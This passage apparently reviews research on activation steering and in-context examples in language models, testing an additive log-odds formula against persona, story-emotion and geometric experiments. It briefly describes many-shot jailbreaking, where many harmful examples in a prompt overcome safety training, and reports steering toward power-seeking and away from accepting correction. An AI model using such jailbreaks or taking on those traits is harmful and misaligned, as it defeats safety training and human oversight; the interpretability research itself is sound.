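To calculate the evidence, they assume that a hypothesis loses a fixed amount of log-likelihood for each answer that doesn't match it. If all N examples match the persona, then c loses nothing and c′ loses the same amount each time, so the evidence grows in proportion to N. Actual models gain less from later examples than from earlier ones. Measurements by Anil and colleagues and others had found that the benefit of extra examples follows a power law. If the nth example adds A/n^α to the log-odds, with α between 0 and 1, the first N examples together add about

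A/(1 − α) × N^(1−α) = γ N^(1−α)

The exponent comes from those measurements, not from Bayes' rule, which with this likelihood would give α = 0. Adding the effect of steering gives the final formula:

log-odds of c = a·m + b + γ N^(1−α)

(An intermediate equation in the paper has a minus sign that would make each matching example count against the persona. The final formula has the plus sign.)

In the paper's terms, steering changes the model's prior and examples in the prompt supply evidence. Behaviour alone can't confirm that division, because the two are added together in the log-odds and a constant added to the sum could belong to either. In practice, calling steering a change in the prior means claiming that a given steering strength shifts the log-odds equally for every prompt.

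### The crossover point

The persona and its absence are equally likely when the log-odds are zero. Solving for N gives the crossover, the number of examples at which the persona takes over:

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

This applies while a·m + b is negative. Once a push makes that sum positive, the model favours the persona without any examples.

With the invented values a = 1.5, b = −4, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5, the evidence from N examples is 0.5√N. Without steering, the log-odds reach zero when √N is 8, which takes 64 examples. At m = 1, √N needs to reach only 5, so the crossover falls to 25 examples, and at m = 2 the crossover falls to 4 examples. With 16 examples in the prompt, the probability of the persona is 0.12 without steering, 0.38 at m = 1 and 0.73 at m = 2.

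Each unit of steering lowers √N* by a/γ = 3, but the first unit reduces the number of examples needed by 39 and the second by 21. One unit has the same effect as adding 9 examples to an empty prompt, or 33 to a prompt that already holds 16, because each additional example has less effect than the one before.

The crossover has some practical importance because prompts with very many examples of harmful answers can overcome a model's safety training, and the change can be abrupt. This technique is known as many-shot jailbreaking. If the formula holds, a few measurements would predict how many examples it takes and how much a given amount of steering would change that number.

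### Testing the formula on persona questions

Bigelow and colleagues took their questions from an existing collection of persona tests. Each question asks whether the model would say a given statement, and the model answers "Yes" or "No". They used 1,000 questions for each of five personas, three with antisocial personality traits and two with nihilistic views. The models gave these personas a low probability at first, which left room for both steering and examples to raise it. "Yes" matched the persona on half of the questions and "No" on the other half, so a vector that only made "Yes" more likely would have gained on one half roughly what it lost on the other.

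The researchers computed the steering vector as a mean difference, using questions followed by a "Yes" or "No" answer. They measured the probability of the matching answer at 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 examples, and at 33 steering strengths between −10 and 10. For each combination, they drew 100 random sequences of examples, each with a random target question, and averaged the probabilities. They then fitted the formula's four parameters to the 725 averages from 29 of the strengths, separately for each model and persona.

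To test whether the formula could predict behaviour as well as fit it, they divided the 29 strengths into nine groups of three neighbouring strengths and one group of two. They left out one group at a time, fitted the formula to the rest, and predicted the behaviour at the omitted strengths. The table gives the correlations between predicted and observed values for the five personas.

| Model | Probability of the matching answer | Crossover point |
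|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, also gave a correlation of 0.98, although it needed only a few examples to adopt a persona. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits the models already tended to claim, such as an interest in science or music. The curves for these traits sometimes rose more sharply or flattened earlier. Part of the drop in correlation may be statistical, since probabilities that start high have less room to vary.

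Another task did not involve personas. The model had to label sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but the labels in the prompt's examples were rotated, so that each had a new meaning. The steering vector was the mean difference between examples with rotated labels and examples with ordinary ones. The model needed many more examples than in the persona tests, but the formula still predicted the probability of the rotated label with a correlation of 0.96. This is evidence that the formula isn't limited to one kind of question or to two possible answers.

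### Which results favour the formula

An S-shaped curve is weak evidence for a linear-direction account, because any probability that rises from near 0 to near 1 will look roughly like an S. A straight line in the log-odds at small steering strengths is not much better evidence, because almost any smooth response looks straight over a short enough range.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, found this initial straight stretch both with steering vectors and when they scaled up or down the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. They used one of the same personas and two sets of open-ended writing tasks, in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, at the layers that Bigelow and colleagues had steered. With both interventions, the log-odds typically rose almost linearly at first, then bent and flattened. A change to the weights doesn't add one fixed vector, because its effect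 on the activation depends on the activation. So the straight stretch doesn't by itself show that a fixed direction is responsible.

Additivity is a more specific prediction. If we plot the log-odds against the number of examples, with one curve for each steering strength, the formula requires all the curves to be parallel. We can compare this with a rival in which steering makes each example count for more:

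log-odds of c = b + (γ + g·m) N^(1−α)

This formula also gives S-shaped curves as N grows, and as m grows if the prompt contains at least one example. With g = 0.375 and the other values as before, it agrees exactly with the additive formula at 16 examples, so an experimenter who tested only that prompt length could not distinguish the two formulas. The table shows the probability of the persona under each formula.

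| Examples in the prompt | Formula | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Additive | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| 0 | Rival | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 16 | Additive | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| 16 | Rival | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| 64 | Additive | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 64 | Rival | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Bigelow and colleagues found a similar response to steering strength at different prompt lengths, and a single value of a fit all of them, as the additive formula requires. With long prompts, though, nearly every probability was close to 1, where the two formulas give almost the same numbers, so most of the evidence for parallel curves must come from the shorter prompts. Bigelow and colleagues don't report how well a rival formula fits the same data, so it is hard to know how much of the 0.98 depends on additivity and how much on the general shape of the curves.

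A further weakness of the correlation, which matters most for the crossover, is that it would still be perfect if every predicted crossover were twice the observed one. Bigelow and colleagues also plot the predicted crossovers over the observed behaviour. The predictions follow the boundary well, which is better evidence than the correlation.

### What the held-out strengths leave untested

Holding out some steering strengths tests whether the formula can predict behaviour at strengths between those used to fit it. Between −1 and 1, the strengths were 0.1 apart, so a held-out strength was never more than 0.2 from one used in the fit. Almost any smooth curve would predict well there. Only the held-out groups at the ends of the full range tested whether the formula could predict the effect of stronger steering than it had been fitted to.

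They did not test the formula on held-out concepts. They estimated a, b, γ and α separately from each persona's answers, so the formula does not predict how strongly a new persona will respond. It also does not predict that steering will have any effect, because a can be 0. Steering had no clear effect on one model, phi-4-mini. They suggest that the model may represent belief nonlinearly, that it may not represent the concept at all, or that their method may have found a poor vector. The formula would fit such a model's answers with a value of a close to zero, so this failure is evidence against the claim that steering works generally, but not against the formula.

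Researchers could run a stricter test with the same kind of data. They could estimate a from prompts without examples, estimate b, γ and α from prompts without steering, and then predict behaviour for every combination of steering and examples without adjusting any parameters. Accurate predictions where probabilities are far from 0 and 1 would be strong evidence for additivity.

*In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, tested the part of the formula that covers examples in the prompt, without steering. The researchers filled the prompt with harmless biographical facts about a notorious historical figure, written as the figure's own answers, and asked the model for its name, birthplace and similar details. In Llama 3.3 70B, the share of answers given as that figure rose along a sigmoid as facts were added and passed 50% at about six facts.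 In GPT-4.1, it levelled off at around 90%. The formula can't reproduce this plateau, because its predicted probability approaches 1 as examples accumulate. Three other sets of facts, about cities, dishes and birds, produced essentially no change of persona with up to 90 facts. The researchers suggest that those facts don't point to any well-known persona the model could adopt.

Berczi and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona and then filled the prompt with ordinary assistant answers. Under the formula, such contrary examples should always lower the log-odds. They generally did, but in lightly trained models the first four to eight examples made the persona more common. In another version, the researchers trained the model to adopt the persona only when a special tag appeared. Contrary examples with the tag lowered the share of answers in character from 60% to 0%, whereas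 similar examples without the tag raised it to 72%. The formula has one running total of evidence, but these results suggest that the model can keep separate totals for different formats. The researchers asked only five identity questions, 20 times each, at every prompt length, so small differences in their percentages are uncertain.

### How averaging can mislead

Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to average probabilities and say that it describes these better than it describes the raw data. Averaging reduces noise, but it can also change the shape of the curve that the formula is supposed to explain.

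Suppose a model favours "No" by 2 units of log-odds and otherwise has no leaning towards or against the persona. Then the log-odds of the answer that matches the persona are −2 on questions where "Yes" matches and +2 where "No" does, and the average probability of a matching answer is 0.5. If a push adds 1.5 to the log-odds of the matching answer on every question, the probabilities become 0.38 and 0.97, which average to 0.67. The log-odds of that average are only 0.73, so the push appears about half as strong as it is.

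The size of this distortion depends on how much the questions differ. If examples in the prompt make the model's answers more uniform, the same steering will appear to have a stronger effect in a longer prompt, and curves that are parallel for each question will not be parallel once averaged. Averaged curves can also look parallel when the individual curves are not.

Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities avoids this distortion. Using a measure from Tan and colleagues (2024), Braun averages the difference between the two answers' logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities) at each steering strength and fits a straight line to the averages. The slope of the line measures how steerable the behaviour is. But the averages can form a perfectly straight line even when prompts respond differently. If half of the prompts respond with a slope of 4 and the other half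 with −1, the average slope is 1.5 at every strength. Braun therefore also measures the share of prompts on which steering lowers the difference. Under the linear account, steering by a given amount has the same effect on every input, so this share tests the account more directly than the line fit does.

### Where the formula stops working

The formula puts no limit on m, but it stops matching the behaviour when m is large. At the largest strengths in Bigelow and colleagues' data, the probability of the matching answer returned to about 50%, even when the prompt was full of examples. In the worked example, the formula predicts that a push of 10 would make the persona almost certain. The return to 50% also means that too strong a push against a rare persona would make matching answers more common, which contradicts the predicted sign symmetry.

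An average of 50% here could come from a model that gives both answers equal probability on every question, or from one that confidently gives the same answer to all of them, since "Yes" matches the persona on exactly half of the questions.

The steering strength at which the collapse began differed between personas. For one of the three antisocial personas, the collapse began at a higher strength than for the others, weak steering had less effect, and the model needed more examples before it adopted the persona. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that this persona's questions carry a weaker signal of the persona, which would reduce the effect of both methods. This is a reasonable guess, and one could test it by checking whether a and γ rise and fall together across many concepts.

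Other experiments found similar limits. *Playing Devil's Advocate*, a 2026 study of sycophancy in Gemma and Qwen, treated a steered rate near 50%, with logits close to those under random vectors, as a sign of steering too hard. In free text, which has no natural floor at 50%, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that traits became stronger at low to moderate strengths and then weaker, while the text lost coherence. Xu and colleagues add a factor to the formula to shrink the effect at large strengths, on the theory that strong steering moves activations outside the region that later layers can handle.

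The effect also depended on the layer. When Bigelow and colleagues tried every second layer at strengths of −1, 0 and 1, steering usually worked well at only one or a few. They then ran the full experiment at each model's best layer, which was 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, 14 in Qwen and 20 in Gemma. The formula does not predict which layer is best, so its success applies only to layers where experiments have already shown that steering works.

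The formula is also limited to a choice between a concept and its absence. *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them* reproduces an experiment by Sarfati and colleagues in which Llama 3.2 1B reads a sequence of numbers and predicts the next one. As the experimenters vary one parameter of the distribution the numbers are drawn from, the activations trace a curve. Adding larger multiples of a fixed vector moves an activation along a straight line, which can stay close to such a curve only for a short distance.

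### Whether prompts and steering change the same thing

Bigelow and colleagues conclude that prompting and steering both change the model's belief in a concept. Additive log-odds are compatible with this, but they would also appear if two separate mechanisms contributed to the answer and the last layer added their contributions.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares what prompting and steering do inside the network. It treats the effect of a prompt as a change to the activations, and finds that common steering methods don't reproduce this change faithfully. Imitating it more closely requires a different steering strength for each token, which can be estimated from the activations. Even this works poorly for complex instructions, which seem to need more than one direction. Prompts and ordinary steering vectors can therefore have similar effects on the answers while acting differently on the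 activations.

In an appendix, Bigelow and colleagues recomputed the steering vector from prompts that already contained examples. After one example, the new vector's cosine with the original dropped suddenly, and it steered less strongly even when scaled to the original length. If the persona has one fixed direction, examples in the prompt should move the activation along it without changing the direction itself. Bigelow and colleagues call the result counter-intuitive and say it needs explaining. It doesn't refute the formula, which they tested with a vector computed without examples, but it does cast doubt on the idea that steering and examples in the prompt both act along a single direction.

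*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes the hidden state as a weighted mixture of persona vectors and measures how the weights change as the prompt gains more statements, rather than inferring the model's belief from "Yes" and "No" answers. In the worked example, one unit of steering has the same effect on the answers as nine examples. If both act on the same quantity, this method should find the same weights for both.

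"Belief" is a strong word for the probability that a model answers in character. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that fine-tuning models on historical personas changed the claims they made much more than it changed the readings of a truth probe. A formula that predicts a persona's answers may therefore not predict such a probe's readings.

### Changing beliefs in stories

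The formula needs a count of equally informative examples. The number of sentences in a story is a poor measure of evidence, because one sentence can matter more than the next ten combined. *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) therefore dropped the formula and measured how a model's judgements changed from one sentence to the next.

They gave Llama-3.1-8B short synthetic stories and, after each sentence, asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was so far. They averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. In one story, a boy falls down a hole, finds frightened creatures trapped in a cave and frees them. The happiness rating dropped when he fell, the sadness rating rose when he found the creatures, and both reversed after the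 rescue.

A linear probe on the layer 9 activations predicted these ratings well. Its root-mean-square error on new stories was 0.09 when the model read only the story, with no question about emotions. The error was also 0.09 for a set of genres, and 0.11 for a set of unrelated concepts. This supports the reading claim in a more natural setting than a list of questions.

Steering was harder. Layer-by-layer measurements showed that adding the probe's weights at one layer changed the activations there, but the change disappeared within a few layers, and the ratings stayed the same. The later layers seemed to correct it. Steering at seven consecutive layers prevented this, and a mean-difference vector worked at a single layer. Here, too, a direction that was good for reading the concept was poor for steering.

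Steering towards sadness also raised the anger ratings and lowered the happiness ratings. The formula's derivation assumes that different concepts have nearly perpendicular directions, which would rule out these side effects. Without that assumption, a push of m along the sadness direction changes the log-odds of anger by m (w_anger · d_sadness). If this dot product is 0.6 and each unit of the push adds 1.5 to the log-odds of sadness, a push of 2 adds 3 to the log-odds of sadness and 1.2 to those of anger.

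Bigelow and colleagues used the model's ratings to place the emotions on a two-dimensional map, where sadness and anger are close together and happiness is far from both. Distances on this map correlated at 0.93 with distances from a 1977 study in which people rated emotion words. They also predicted the side effects of steering, meaning how much steering towards one emotion would change the ratings of another, with a correlation of 0.65. The correlation was 0.42 for genres, and the map did not help predict side effects for the unrelated concepts. It isn't clear whether these figures include each concept's effect on itself, where the distance is zero and the effect is largest. If they do, they overstate how well the map predicts side effects.

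Steering with mean differences changed the unintended concepts less than steering with probe weights did, but its largest effect on the intended concept was also smaller. Since the two methods reached different strengths, this doesn't show which has fewer side effects for the same effect on the intended concept.

Whether the extra anger counts against the linear account depends on whether anger and sadness can vary independently in these stories. Events that make a story sad, such as cruelty or injustice, often make it angry too. A reader who learned that a story was sadder than they had thought might reasonably raise their estimate of its anger. Steering may have led the model to the same inference, in which case the change in anger follows from the change in sadness and is not a separate fault of the vector. Researchers could test this by rewriting a story until the model rates it as sad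 as the steered version, then comparing the anger ratings. If steering raises anger more than the rewriting does, the difference is a side effect of the steering.

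## Where the response to steering strength departs from the linear prediction

If every unit of steering adds the same amount to the log-odds, the probability of the behaviour should approach 100% and stay there. Bigelow and colleagues instead saw it return to about 50% at their largest strengths, and the decline can begin at much lower strengths. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (*In-Distribution Steering*, 2025) steered six models by adding a mean difference multiplied by a fixed factor. On an open-ended refusal task, raising the factor from 1 to 1.5 made steering less successful in four of the six. Of the answers in which Llama-3.2-1B had not shown the target behaviour, steering corrected 73% at a factor of 1 but only 5% at 1.5.

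As steering strength increases, the log-odds can flatten or reverse, or the model can stop producing coherent text. In Gemma-2-2B, another method that Vogels and colleagues tested steered more than three times as strongly on average, and one of the resulting answers broke down into fragments and a repeated "Here". Whether such a breakdown shows up in the results depends on the measure. A string of joyful words will get the highest score if the judge counts any joyful word, but will be scored as a decline in the trait if the judge requires a joyful answer.

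### Measuring strength against the activation's length

Steering coefficients from different papers are not comparable, because a coefficient only multiplies the steering vector, which may itself be long or short. For a coefficient α, a steering vector v and an activation h, a comparable quantity is

normalised strength = α‖v‖ / ‖h‖

where ‖v‖ and ‖h‖ are the lengths of the two vectors. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, looked up the most likely tokens at a coefficient of 200 when they used raw mean differences, and at 2,000 when they first scaled the vectors to length 1. Neither number shows how far the activations moved relative to their own length.

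The activation's length matters as much as the size of the push. A push of 10 units is 200% of the length of an activation of length 5, but 0.1% of one of length 10,000. Such differences in length occur in practice, as with Gemma's very long activations in Sadeghi and Becker's tests.

Activation lengths also vary between tokens within a model. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) measured them in seven models. In Llama and Qwen, the lengths were fairly uniform at middle and later layers, although the first token of a prompt had a separate distribution. In Gemma, they varied much more at most layers, probably because of where the normalisation steps are placed. The same coefficient can therefore push one token's activation strongly and the next one's weakly, so a paper that reports steering strength as a fraction of the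 average activation length should also specify which tokens it averaged over.

### What a push does to angle and length

Suppose an activation has length 10 and no component along the steering direction. Adding 5 units along that direction turns the activation by 27 degrees, the angle whose tangent is 5/10, and lengthens it to √(10² + 5²) = 11.2. The last two columns of the table show its two components after we scale it back to length 10.

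| Push | Normalised strength | Turn | New length | Component along the steering direction, rescaled | Component along the original activation, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0° | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 50% | 27° | 11.2 | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 100% | 45° | 14.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 200% | 63° | 22.4 | 8.9 | 4.5 |

Transformers similarly normalise the activation to a roughly standard length before each block of computation and again before the output. Even if the log-odds are a linear function of the rescaled activation, they flatten as steering increases. The first 5 units of steering raise the relevant component of the rescaled activation by 4.5, the next 5 by 2.6 and the next 10 by only 1.9, and no amount of steering can raise it above 10.

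The geometric explanation competes with the belief-updating one, in which the probability levels off as it approaches 1 while the log-odds keep rising. Xu and colleagues found that the log-odds also bent and flattened. The geometry can explain this flattening, which is inconsistent with log-odds that rise in a straight line without limit.

Rescaling also weakens the prompt: after a push of 20, the original activation contributes less than half as much as it did before. Both effects are slight for small pushes. The rescaled component is 4% below the linear prediction when the push is 30% of the activation's length, and 29% below when it is 100%. Geometry alone would therefore make steering look linear at first and depart from linearity as the push grows.

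### Why a word can become more likely and then less likely

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive response curves for a much simpler model. They assign every word to exactly one concept and let each context contain words from only one concept. A word's probability depends only on whether its concept matches the context's, and the model has learned these probabilities perfectly. It keeps one vector for each context and converts it into word scores with a single matrix, so no layers follow the steered vector.

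Under these assumptions, steering with a mean difference multiplies each word's probability by an exponential factor and then rescales the results to add up to 1:

p_α(z) ∝ p(z) × e^(αM(z))

M(z) is the average log-probability of the word z in contexts with the target concept, minus its average in the contrasting contexts. Suppose M is 0 for "table", 1 for "glad" and 2 for "ecstatic", and these are the only words in the model's vocabulary.

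| Steering strength | "table" | "glad" | "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 41% | 34% | 25% |
| 4 | 2% | 15% | 82% |
| 6 | 0% | 2% | 98% |

The probability of "glad" peaks at a steering strength of about 2.2, then falls as "ecstatic", which has a higher M, becomes more likely. Yet the log of the ratio of the probability of "ecstatic" to that of "glad" rises by exactly 1 for every unit of steering. A researcher who measured joy only by the probability of "glad" would therefore report a reversal, even though the model is linear by construction.

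The general theorem is similar. As steering strength increases, words with the highest M keep becoming more likely, those with the lowest M keep becoming less likely, and all the others become more likely up to a single peak and then less likely. Words from the target concept peak at higher strengths than other words, and the concept's total probability follows an S-shaped curve.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, as steering strength grows without limit, the word probabilities of a real transformer approach values that don't depend on the prompt. This happens because the steering vector eventually outweighs everything else in the residual stream, and the final normalisation leaves only its direction.

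This would explain the return to 50% in the persona tests, because a model that treats every question alike matches the persona half the time. Researchers could check this by testing whether the strongly steered answers still vary from question to question.

The experiments covered 12 concepts in 11 models, from 9 million to 8 billion parameters. The curves for single words rose and fell as predicted. To measure whole concepts, the researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts and used another model to judge whether the concept was present. Most of these curves were roughly S-shaped, but the fit was poorer for lying than for joy, and poorer at early layers. One curve, for Gemma 3 1B steered towards evil, rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise came largely from the judge model counting words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, and giving it a more precise prompt made that rise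 much smaller.

The judge accepted any related word, even in a sentence that made no sense. This may be why these curves generally kept rising, whereas *What Can We Actually Steer?* found that traits weakened as the text lost coherence.

The theory also predicts damage to ordinary text. For small α, the model's average loss (the negative log-probability of the correct next token) should rise by

½ × α² × (average variance of M)

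On a million tokens of web text, the loss followed a U shape around a steering strength of zero and levelled off at large strengths, as expected once the output no longer depends on the prompt. The proof that any steering makes predictions worse assumes perfect training, but a real model makes errors that a small amount of steering might happen to correct.

These results don't refute linear-direction accounts. A single word's probability can reverse direction as steering strength increases even when the steering is linear, and the limit result restricts the linear response in real transformers to strengths at which the prompt still affects the output.

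### Separating angle from length

Adding a vector changes both the angle and the length of an activation, so an ordinary dose-response curve mixes the two effects. Aparin and Gaintseva separated them in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using datasets on truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. They first trained probes on the raw activations, on activations scaled to length 1, and on the lengths alone. Probes trained on the scaled activations did about as well as those trained on the raw ones, while probes trained on the lengths alone did hardly better than chance.

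They then steered each token to a chosen cosine with the steering direction. For an activation of length r that starts with cosine c, reaching cosine γ by addition takes a push of

α = r × [γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c]

with a steering vector of length 1. If the activation starts at right angles, the four cosines in the study (0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7) take pushes of 10%, 31%, 58% and 98% of its length. The starting angle makes a large difference. An activation that starts with a cosine of 0.2 needs only 37% of its length to reach 0.5, while one that starts at −0.2 needs 77%.

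Adding the vector also lengthens the activation. Aparin and Gaintseva compared addition with a rotation that reached the same cosine with the vector but kept the activation's original length. At high cosines, rotation did much more damage than addition. It lowered MMLU accuracy further and caused a far larger rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how poorly the model predicts that text.

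They then lengthened the rotated activations without changing their direction. At a cosine of 0.7, making them 20% longer reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. Across all the lengths they tried, the rate of the target behaviour changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. If behaviour depended on the raw component along the steering direction, a 20% increase should have had a clearer effect, so the small change supports the idea that behaviour depends on the angle. Four cosines are too few to show whether the log-odds are linear in the cosine.

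Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more capacity to hold the rest of the context. In geometric terms, rotating an activation from a right angle with the steering direction to a cosine of 0.7 shrinks the component that comes from the prompt to 71% of its original size. Lengthening the result by 20% brings that component back to 86%. Plain addition of the steering vector never shrinks it. Later layers keep adding their own outputs to the activation, and these may more easily outweigh a smaller prompt component.

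One of the study's results doesn't fit this explanation. With a single coefficient for all tokens, scaling the steered activations back to their original length made little difference, although the directions were again identical. So the extra length sometimes helps and sometimes hardly matters, and the study doesn't explain why.

This account changes how the intervention should be made but is still compatible with linear directions. It is also a reason to plot behaviour against the cosine as well as the coefficient, because a response that is linear in one is nonlinear in the other.

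### Following a curve instead of a line

If ordinary activations lie on a curved surface, steering in a straight line soon moves them off it, so as steering strength increases, the behaviour should improve at first and then deteriorate. Steering that follows the surface should keep working at higher strengths.

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, built a push of this kind. They convert activations into new coordinates that include products of two or three of the original entries, find the mean difference there, move along it and convert the result back. A straight line in the new coordinates is generally a curve in the old ones. On artificial data spread over patches of a sphere, the straight and curved pushes did about equally well when curvature was low, but the curved push stayed about three times closer to the data when curvature was high.

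They then steered two small language models. The table gives the largest change in the probability of choosing an answer, in percentage points. For written answers, it gives the change in a judge's score out of 100.

| Behaviour | Llama-3.2-1B, linear | Llama-3.2-1B, curved | Phi-3.5-mini, linear | Phi-3.5-mini, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness (choice) | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| Wealth-seeking (choice) | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
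| Power-seeking (choice) | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Accepting correction (choice) | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Humour (written) | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |
| Rudeness (written) | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |
| Excitement (written) | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |
| Sadness (written) | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |

Curved steering did better than linear steering in ten of 16 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in five, so the paper's claim of consistent improvement is too strong. In Llama, it did worse on three of the four written traits, two of them by a wide margin. In Phi, linear steering hardly changed the choices but changed the written traits by 61 to 90 points. Curvature could explain that difference, but so could linear coefficients that were too small for the choice questions. Comparing both methods at the same normalised strength, or with the same limit on side effects, would help tell these explanations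 apart.

Raval and colleagues also tried to measure the curvature directly. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress activations into short codes and reconstruct them, and used these to estimate the shortest route between two activations along the surface. They divided the length of this route by the straight-line distance and treated ratios far from 1 as evidence against a linear space. But in the main text they define the straight-line distance as the distance between the codes, so a ratio above 1 is not enough to show curvature. If the space were flat and distances between codes were a third of those between activations, every ratio would be 3.

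Their analysis of clusters is more informative. For Llama and the questions about accepting correction, they grouped similar activations and computed a mean difference for each group. These vectors pointed in noticeably different directions from the overall mean difference. But linear steering did slightly better in this case, so the differences between groups didn't make the single direction useless.

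If the curved-surface account is right, a linear direction would apply only within one region of activation space and a range of steering strengths. Linear steering could still work within those limits, because a curved surface is nearly flat over short distances.

### Overlapping concepts and the cylinder

Steering also affects some prompts much more than others. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, try to explain this while keeping the claim that activations are sums of concept directions. They drop the requirement that independent concepts have perpendicular directions, which cannot be met once there are more concepts than dimensions.

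Each prompt has its own axis, defined as the difference between the activation for the original prompt and the activation for a version that asks for the concept. A steering vector has one part along this axis and another at right angles to it. The part along the axis should move the output steadily towards the concept. The other part should speed up or slow down this movement, depending on its direction around the axis. The helpful directions differ between prompts, and according to the hypothesis nobody can work them out from the axis and the steering vector. Each prompt should therefore have its own dose-response curve, with the concept appearing at a lower steering strength for some prompts than for others.

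Gao and colleagues tested this on 100 concepts in Gemma-2B and LLaMA-2-7B. As they shrank the off-axis part of the steering vector, both the concept and incoherent text appeared at higher coefficients. When they compared pairs of prompts, those with similar axes did not begin to show the concept at similar strengths (correlation −0.03).

A simpler linear account predicts both results. Suppose the concept has one direction for all prompts and the mean difference recovers it, while the axis for a single prompt is noisy and lies 60 degrees away. Projecting the steering vector onto that axis halves its length and leaves a quarter of its effect on the concept. The concept and the incoherence will then both appear at higher steering strengths, because the projected vector is shorter and less aligned with the concept's direction. Under the additive formula, the strength at which a concept appears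 also depends on how much the prompt already favours it, so pairs of prompts with similar axes need not have similar strengths.

A useful control would replace the off-axis part with a random vector of the same length, also at right angles to the axis. If the concept then appeared just as early, the off-axis part would matter only through its size. If the concept appeared later, this would show that the off-axis part carries information about it, which both accounts allow. To distinguish the two accounts, the researchers would have to rotate the off-axis part around the axis and test whether the rotation that works best differs between prompts.

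With a fixed linear readout, adding the same steering vector shifts the log-odds equally for every prompt, whether or not the concept directions are perpendicular, so overlap between directions cannot by itself make the effect vary between prompts. Overlap explains side effects on other concepts, but differences between prompts also require later layers that respond differently to different activations. The cylindrical hypothesis retains linear directions but not the prediction that steering one concept leaves others unchanged. Its further claim about prompts needs a test that the simpler account would fail.

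### Keeping activations within their usual range

Other researchers keep the straight push but limit its size. Vogels and colleagues collect activations from prompts on which the model already shows the target behaviour and reduce them to their main directions of variation. They then measure how many standard deviations a new activation is from this group, allowing for correlations between directions. At each token, they apply the largest push that keeps the activation within the distance that covers 95% of the group.

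Suppose two directions remain, each scaled so that the group has a standard deviation of 1, and the limit is a distance of 2.5 from the group's centre at (0, 0). Steering changes only the first coordinate. An activation at (−5, 1.5) can move up to 7 units, to (2, 1.5), which is 2.5 from the centre. One at (−1, 1.5) can move only 3 units, to the same point. An activation at (−5, 3) cannot come within the limit, so the method moves it 5 units to (0, 3), the point closest to the centre that it can reach.

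On three open-ended tasks, the method's average success score ranged from 0.43 to 0.64 across the six models, where 1 means that steering corrected every answer that lacked the target behaviour. A fixed factor of 1 scored only 0.26 to 0.41, but it produced slightly more natural text, as measured by perplexity.

Some of the adaptive method's advantage may come from stronger steering. In Gemma-2-2B, its factor averaged 0.33 over layers and tokens on a task about preferring immediate rewards, compared with 0.08 for the fixed factor of 1. The refusal task allows a fairer comparison, because a fixed factor of 1.5 would average about 0.12, the same as the adaptive method. The adaptive method scored 0.92 and the fixed factor 0.69, so it seems to matter which tokens and layers are steered more strongly. But the fixed factor of 1 scored 0.93 on this task with less steering and more natural text.

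It is also unclear whether leaving the usual range causes the breakdown. In tests on Gemma-2-2B, slightly looser limits worked slightly better. The method keeps only enough directions to explain 40% of the variance, so an activation could be far outside its usual range in the directions left out. The method adjusts the steering strength and uses a linear direction throughout. It avoids the strengths at which the linear prediction is most likely to fail, so its results are not evidence for or against that prediction.

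### An experiment on which the accounts disagree

The additive formula and the rescaling account make different predictions about how much the prompt matters under strong steering. A researcher could take a set of questions and prepare two prompts, one with examples of a persona and one without. Suppose the log-odds of the persona are 0 with the examples and −4 without them, the activations have length 10 and start at right angles to the steering direction, and each unit of steering adds 0.4. If rescaling affects the whole sum, the log-odds at a push of m are

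(log-odds from the prompt + 0.4m) / √(1 + (m/10)²)

| Push | Additive: no examples | Additive: examples | Additive: gap | Rescaled: no examples | Rescaled: examples | Rescaled: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | −4.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | −2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | −1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 1.8 |

Under the additive formula, the examples add 4 units at every steering strength. Under rescaling, they add only 1.8 units at the largest push, and both curves approach the same limit of 4. A random push at right angles to both the activation and the readout provides a second test. It should leave the gap between the curves at 4 under the additive formula but shrink it to 1.8 under rescaling, because it turns the activation just as far away from the prompt.

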